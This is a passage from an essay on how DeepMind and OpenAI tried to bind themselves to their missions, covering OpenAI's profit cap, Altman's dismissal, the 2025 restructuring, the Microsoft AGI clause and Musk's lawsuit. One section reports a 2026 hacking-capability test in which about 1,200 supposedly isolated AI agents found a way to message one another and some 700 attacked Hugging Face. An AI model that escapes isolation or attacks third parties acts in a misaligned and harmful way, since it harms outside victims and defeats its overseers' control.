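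Leaving would also have been difficult because Google owned DeepMind's shares, software and patents. Without Google's consent, the researchers would have had to resign and start again. They still had some bargaining power, because Google had bought DeepMind mainly for its researchers and would have lost much of what it paid for if they left.

Google resisted giving up control. It was using machine learning in more and more of its products, which made an independent DeepMind a greater risk to its business each year. The talks continued for years, and DeepMind's leaders never carried out their plan to leave. In April 2021 they told the staff that the negotiations had ended without the independence they wanted. Suleyman had already moved to Google.

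Project Mario is good evidence that DeepMind's leaders cared about who controlled AGI. They negotiated in private, so they were not seeking publicity, and they risked their relationship with the company that paid for everything. A founder who only wanted power for himself might also have sought more independence from his employer, but he would have had little reason to give three seats to outsiders. But Hassabis stayed when Google refused. He had accepted Google's ownership in 2014 because he needed its computers, and by 2021 he needed many more of them.

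### OpenAI's charity and its profit cap

OpenAI's founders had at first avoided this problem by setting up a non-profit, which has no shareholders and whose directors have a legal duty to pursue its stated purpose. This structure also made it hard to raise billions of dollars, and the 2017 fight over control ended without a solution.

In March 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money but remained under the charity's control. Fortune (2019) reported that the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and any return beyond that would go to the charity. OpenAI told investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation", because nobody knew what role money would play after AGI.

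Few investments ever return 100 times the money put in, so the cap would have made no difference to an ordinary software company. It could have mattered enormously if OpenAI built AGI and earned a large part of the world's income. The founders had thus limited profits only in the future they said they expected, which is consistent with believing in AGI but also meant that they gave up very little in 2019.

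Greg Brockman told Fortune that OpenAI could refuse to license any particular technology. If licensing something was "contrary to the mission, we won't do it," he said. OpenAI had shown some restraint that February, when it announced the language model GPT-2 but held back the full version for nine months because people might misuse it. But GPT-2 was not yet a product, so waiting cost OpenAI little revenue.

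### The removal and return of Altman

The charity's main power was that its board could dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Sutskever, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner and the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. They did not need permission from Microsoft or any other investor.

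Altman was back within five days. Microsoft offered jobs to him and anyone who wanted to follow, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's models and supplied the computers that ran them, so the staff could have continued much of their work there. Many of them also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Sutskever changed sides and signed the letter. Of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

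The New York Times reported that during those days Toner told OpenAI's executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. The wording supported her, because the mission was to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, and a charity's directors might reasonably conclude that humanity would be safer without a particular laboratory. But nearly everyone at OpenAI had joined to build AGI, and they could leave. If the directors had used their legal power to close the company, its staff would have resumed their work at Microsoft.

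It is less clear that the board dismissed Altman to protect the mission. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events for the new board and concluded in March 2024 that concerns about product safety had not caused the decision, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Toner has since said that the directors could not oversee the company because they could not rely on what Altman told them, and gave the example that they had learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Both accounts can be right, because a board with no complaint about a particular product still needs honest information to do its job. Altman's return shows that the board's formal power had little effect once the staff and Microsoft opposed it, but it doesn't show that the board was right about him.

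### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to convert its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. OpenAI's charity would have received shares but lost control. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, OpenAI decided to keep the charity in control. It completed a revised restructuring on 28 October and acknowledged that it had made several changes because of the talks.

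The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company. It controls the company through a separate kind of share, called Class N stock, which gives it nearly complete power over who sits on the board. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, point out that the Foundation could sell its entire 26% and keep this power. They belong to a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, and they object that no independent appraiser confirmed that the Foundation got fair value for what it gave up.

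The Foundation gave up, among other things, its claim to profits above the cap, so investors' returns are now unlimited. The founders had designed the cap for a world in which AGI made a few people immensely rich, and OpenAI removed it while still telling the public that it expected to build AGI. The Foundation's stake is worth close to $200 billion, far more than any donor ever gave it, but under the old terms it would have received most of the profits if they grew far beyond the cap.

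The attorneys general also obtained a rule that the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when making decisions about safety and security. A committee of the Foundation's board can delay or stop a model's release. The committee's chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. He testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more information had caused other delays, and that nobody had resisted.

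Those delays are the clearest evidence that OpenAI's mission has stopped the company from doing something it had planned. It is hard to judge how much they matter, because OpenAI has not said which models the committee delayed or for how long. A week's wait for a missing test result would matter much less than a refusal to release a profitable product.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of critics that follows OpenAI's compliance with the agreement, found other reasons to doubt the oversight. Every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The committee's members worked part-time, and the group found no evidence that they had their own staff. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization", though the charity's most important job is to supervise the company.

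The committee faced its biggest challenge in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities. About 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had connected suspicious activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company repaired it and resumed similar tests three days later. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models had carried out the attack.

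Not For Private Gain argues that these decisions may have broken the rule about considering only the mission. That claim goes beyond the evidence, because the staff could have misjudged the danger without considering profits. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about the earlier warnings. If it did not, the rule had little chance of influencing the decisions it was written for. OpenAI did slow some of its training in August while it prepared new safeguards, and restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

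The stock market is likely to put more pressure on the mission. Fortune (2026) reported in June that OpenAI had filed to go public, and quoted the analyst Nate Elliott as saying that it had few other sources for the enormous sums it needed. Aguilar and Bracy warn that new shareholders may not realise that a charity can put its mission ahead of their returns. They also say that California's attorney general has confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI, but not what it concerns.

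### The AGI clause

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft more directly limited what an investor could own. When Microsoft invested in 2019, it got rights only to what OpenAI called its "pre-AGI technologies". OpenAI later explained that the charity's board would decide when the company had achieved AGI, and that Microsoft's licence would not cover such a system. Microsoft could therefore pay for most of the work without having rights to any AGI that resulted.

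*OpenAI's Future with Microsoft Hangs on the Limits of AI Intelligence* (Jin, 2025) reports that some Microsoft executives objected in 2019 that the clause was arbitrary and unenforceable. Satya Nadella accepted it because Microsoft was far behind in AI. OpenAI badly needed the money, but for once it had enough bargaining power to get a term that served its mission.

The executives had a point about enforcement. Two companies with billions of dollars at stake could argue for years about what the Charter means by "most economically valuable work". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the changes that they made to the terms:

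| Date | How the companies would recognise AGI | What AGI would change for Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's Charter definition | Its licence would not cover AGI |
| 2023 | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits | Its rights would end only after this test |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an expert panel verifies it | It would lose some exclusive rights but keep access to models through 2032 |
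| April 2026 | No test mentioned | Nothing in the announced terms |

The Information reported the profit test in December 2024, citing documents that OpenAI had given to investors. OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. This was easier to measure than the Charter's definition, but a narrow program might pass if it dominated a large enough market, and a machine that could do any job would fail if OpenAI gave its services away.

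The test also turned the clause into a protection for investors. The clause was meant to keep AGI from belonging to an investor, and in its first form, the board could in principle have declared AGI early and left Microsoft with very little. Under the 2023 terms, OpenAI's systems could not count as AGI until they were capable of earning enough to pay the early investors everything the cap allowed.

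In October 2025, as part of the restructuring, the companies gave a panel of independent experts the final decision on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights until AGI, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. An outside panel was a sensible improvement, since OpenAI gained from declaring AGI and Microsoft from denying it. But Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft would also have access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including any models that qualified as AGI. This removed the main reason for deciding whether OpenAI had reached AGI.

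They said in February 2026 that the definition and the process had not changed, but they changed the agreement again two months later. OpenAI (2026) said that Microsoft would have a non-exclusive licence to its models and products through 2032, and that OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes from that phrase that the AGI clause no longer applies. OpenAI did not mention the expert panel or the rights to its research methods, so a small part of the clause might remain in the unpublished contract. Under the announced terms, AGI no longer affects what Microsoft pays, receives or may use.

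In return, OpenAI can now sell its products through any cloud provider. Both companies also gained certainty, which matters to a company preparing to sell shares. Later in 2026, according to Not For Private Gain, Altman predicted that by the end of the year OpenAI would have built a system he considered AGI, initially for its own use. Microsoft would have had no licence to that system under the 2019 terms, but the present terms let it use any model or product OpenAI makes until 2032.

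### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024, accusing it of betraying its mission. He withdrew that case in June and filed a new one in federal court in August. His main claim was breach of charitable trust. When a donor gives money for a particular charitable purpose, the recipient may have a legal duty to use it only for that purpose. Musk said that his donations had created such a duty and that Altman and Brockman had broken it by turning OpenAI into a business.

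He also claimed that the two men had unjustly enriched themselves and that Microsoft had helped them break the trust. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he wanted the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure and direct $150 billion to a charitable trust. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* adds that he asked for Altman's removal from the board.

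OpenAI (2025) had tried to end the case before trial by arguing that there was no charitable trust and that Musk had no right to enforce one. Donors usually cannot sue a charity over how it spends their gifts and must leave that to the state attorney general. Musk's lawyers argued in trial briefs that he could sue because OpenAI and Altman had solicited his donations, according to MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026).

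During the three-week trial in Oakland, Musk testified that he had supported a for-profit entity but objected to "stealing the charity," according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). He said the for-profit arm had overshadowed the mission and given the defendants stakes worth billions of dollars. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI denied promising to keep OpenAI a non-profit forever. They said Musk knew this and was suing because he had failed to get control of the company. Their lawyers added that his donations had no conditions attached and that OpenAI had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind.

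On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. California law gave him a limited time to sue after he knew, or should have known, about the alleged harm. The American Bazaar lists the cut-off dates for his three claims as 5 August 2021, 5 August 2022 and 14 November 2021. The first date is exactly three years before he filed the federal case. OpenAI had created its capped-profit company and taken Microsoft's first billion in 2019, so the jurors had reason to think that Musk could have sued earlier.

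The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims against OpenAI, its leaders and Microsoft. She said there was so much evidence for the finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust. The Decoder (2026) reports that the jury answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form. Musk wrote afterwards that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly stolen a charity and that "The only question is WHEN they did it!" The jury found only that his complaint came too late, so the verdict neither supports his accusation nor clears the defendants of it.

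Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but there appears to be no public report that he has done so. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that he would struggle, because appeals courts rarely overturn a jury's findings of fact. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, from the University of Western Australia, predicts that any appeal will be about a narrow legal question, such as when a reasonable person should have noticed that OpenAI had changed. So even if Musk won, the court would probably not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose.

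### Two readings of the record

One reading is that the founders believed in the mission but lacked power over its funders. DeepMind's history supports this best. Its founders asked Google for an ethics board and a review agreement when they could have asked only for more money, and then spent years negotiating for independent directors. They failed because Google owned the company and they needed its computers. OpenAI's directors similarly failed in November 2023 because Microsoft supplied the computers and was ready to hire the staff.

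On this reading, OpenAI's choice to be a charity also matters. People who cared only about money would probably not have given control of the company to directors who could dismiss them, or offered Microsoft a contract that excluded artificial general intelligence, the most valuable thing OpenAI might build. Each of these terms made it harder to raise money, and OpenAI had to renegotiate them for years.

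The other reading is that the mission did not constrain the companies because the founders never meant it to. Most of the limits applied only if somebody built AGI, so the founders gave up little when they agreed to them. As AGI came to seem closer, OpenAI dropped the cap on profits and then the clause that kept AGI from Microsoft. Its founders had also agreed privately, within weeks of the launch, that its openness would not last. In court, OpenAI's own lawyers argued that Musk's gifts came without conditions. Lawyers choose arguments to help their client, but this one is hard to reconcile with the claim that the mission has always governed what OpenAI does.

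OpenAI fits the story of sincere founders defeated by their funders less well than DeepMind does, because OpenAI's founders were on both sides. In November 2023, Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman, and Brockman resigned in protest. The board was trying to control Altman, and Microsoft's support helped him return. In 2024, OpenAI's leaders proposed that the charity should lose control, because they wanted to raise more money and had decided that the charity was an obstacle. Microsoft did not force them to make this proposal.

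The founders could sincerely have thought that this served the mission. If OpenAI had to be at the forefront to make AGI safe, as its Charter claims, almost anything that raised money also helped humanity. A mission interpreted this way can motivate people to work very hard without ever requiring them to stop. This interpretation would explain how the founders could worry about AGI in private and still repeatedly remove the limits they had set on themselves.

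The limits lasted longest where somebody outside the company could enforce them. The board lost its power over Altman in five days because his supporters could leave, but OpenAI could not ignore the attorneys general, who kept the charity in control. They had that authority only because the founders had registered OpenAI as a charity in 2015. Even if the founders did not expect the mission to bind them, the registration let public officials hold their successors to part of it.

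The Charter's most demanding promise remains untested. OpenAI has promised that if another safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and help it. The Charter says a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years. The restructuring agreement requires OpenAI to keep the Charter, and the promise is still on OpenAI's website. But according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has said little in public about its current view of the promise, and new shareholders would have a strong interest in the promise never taking effect.
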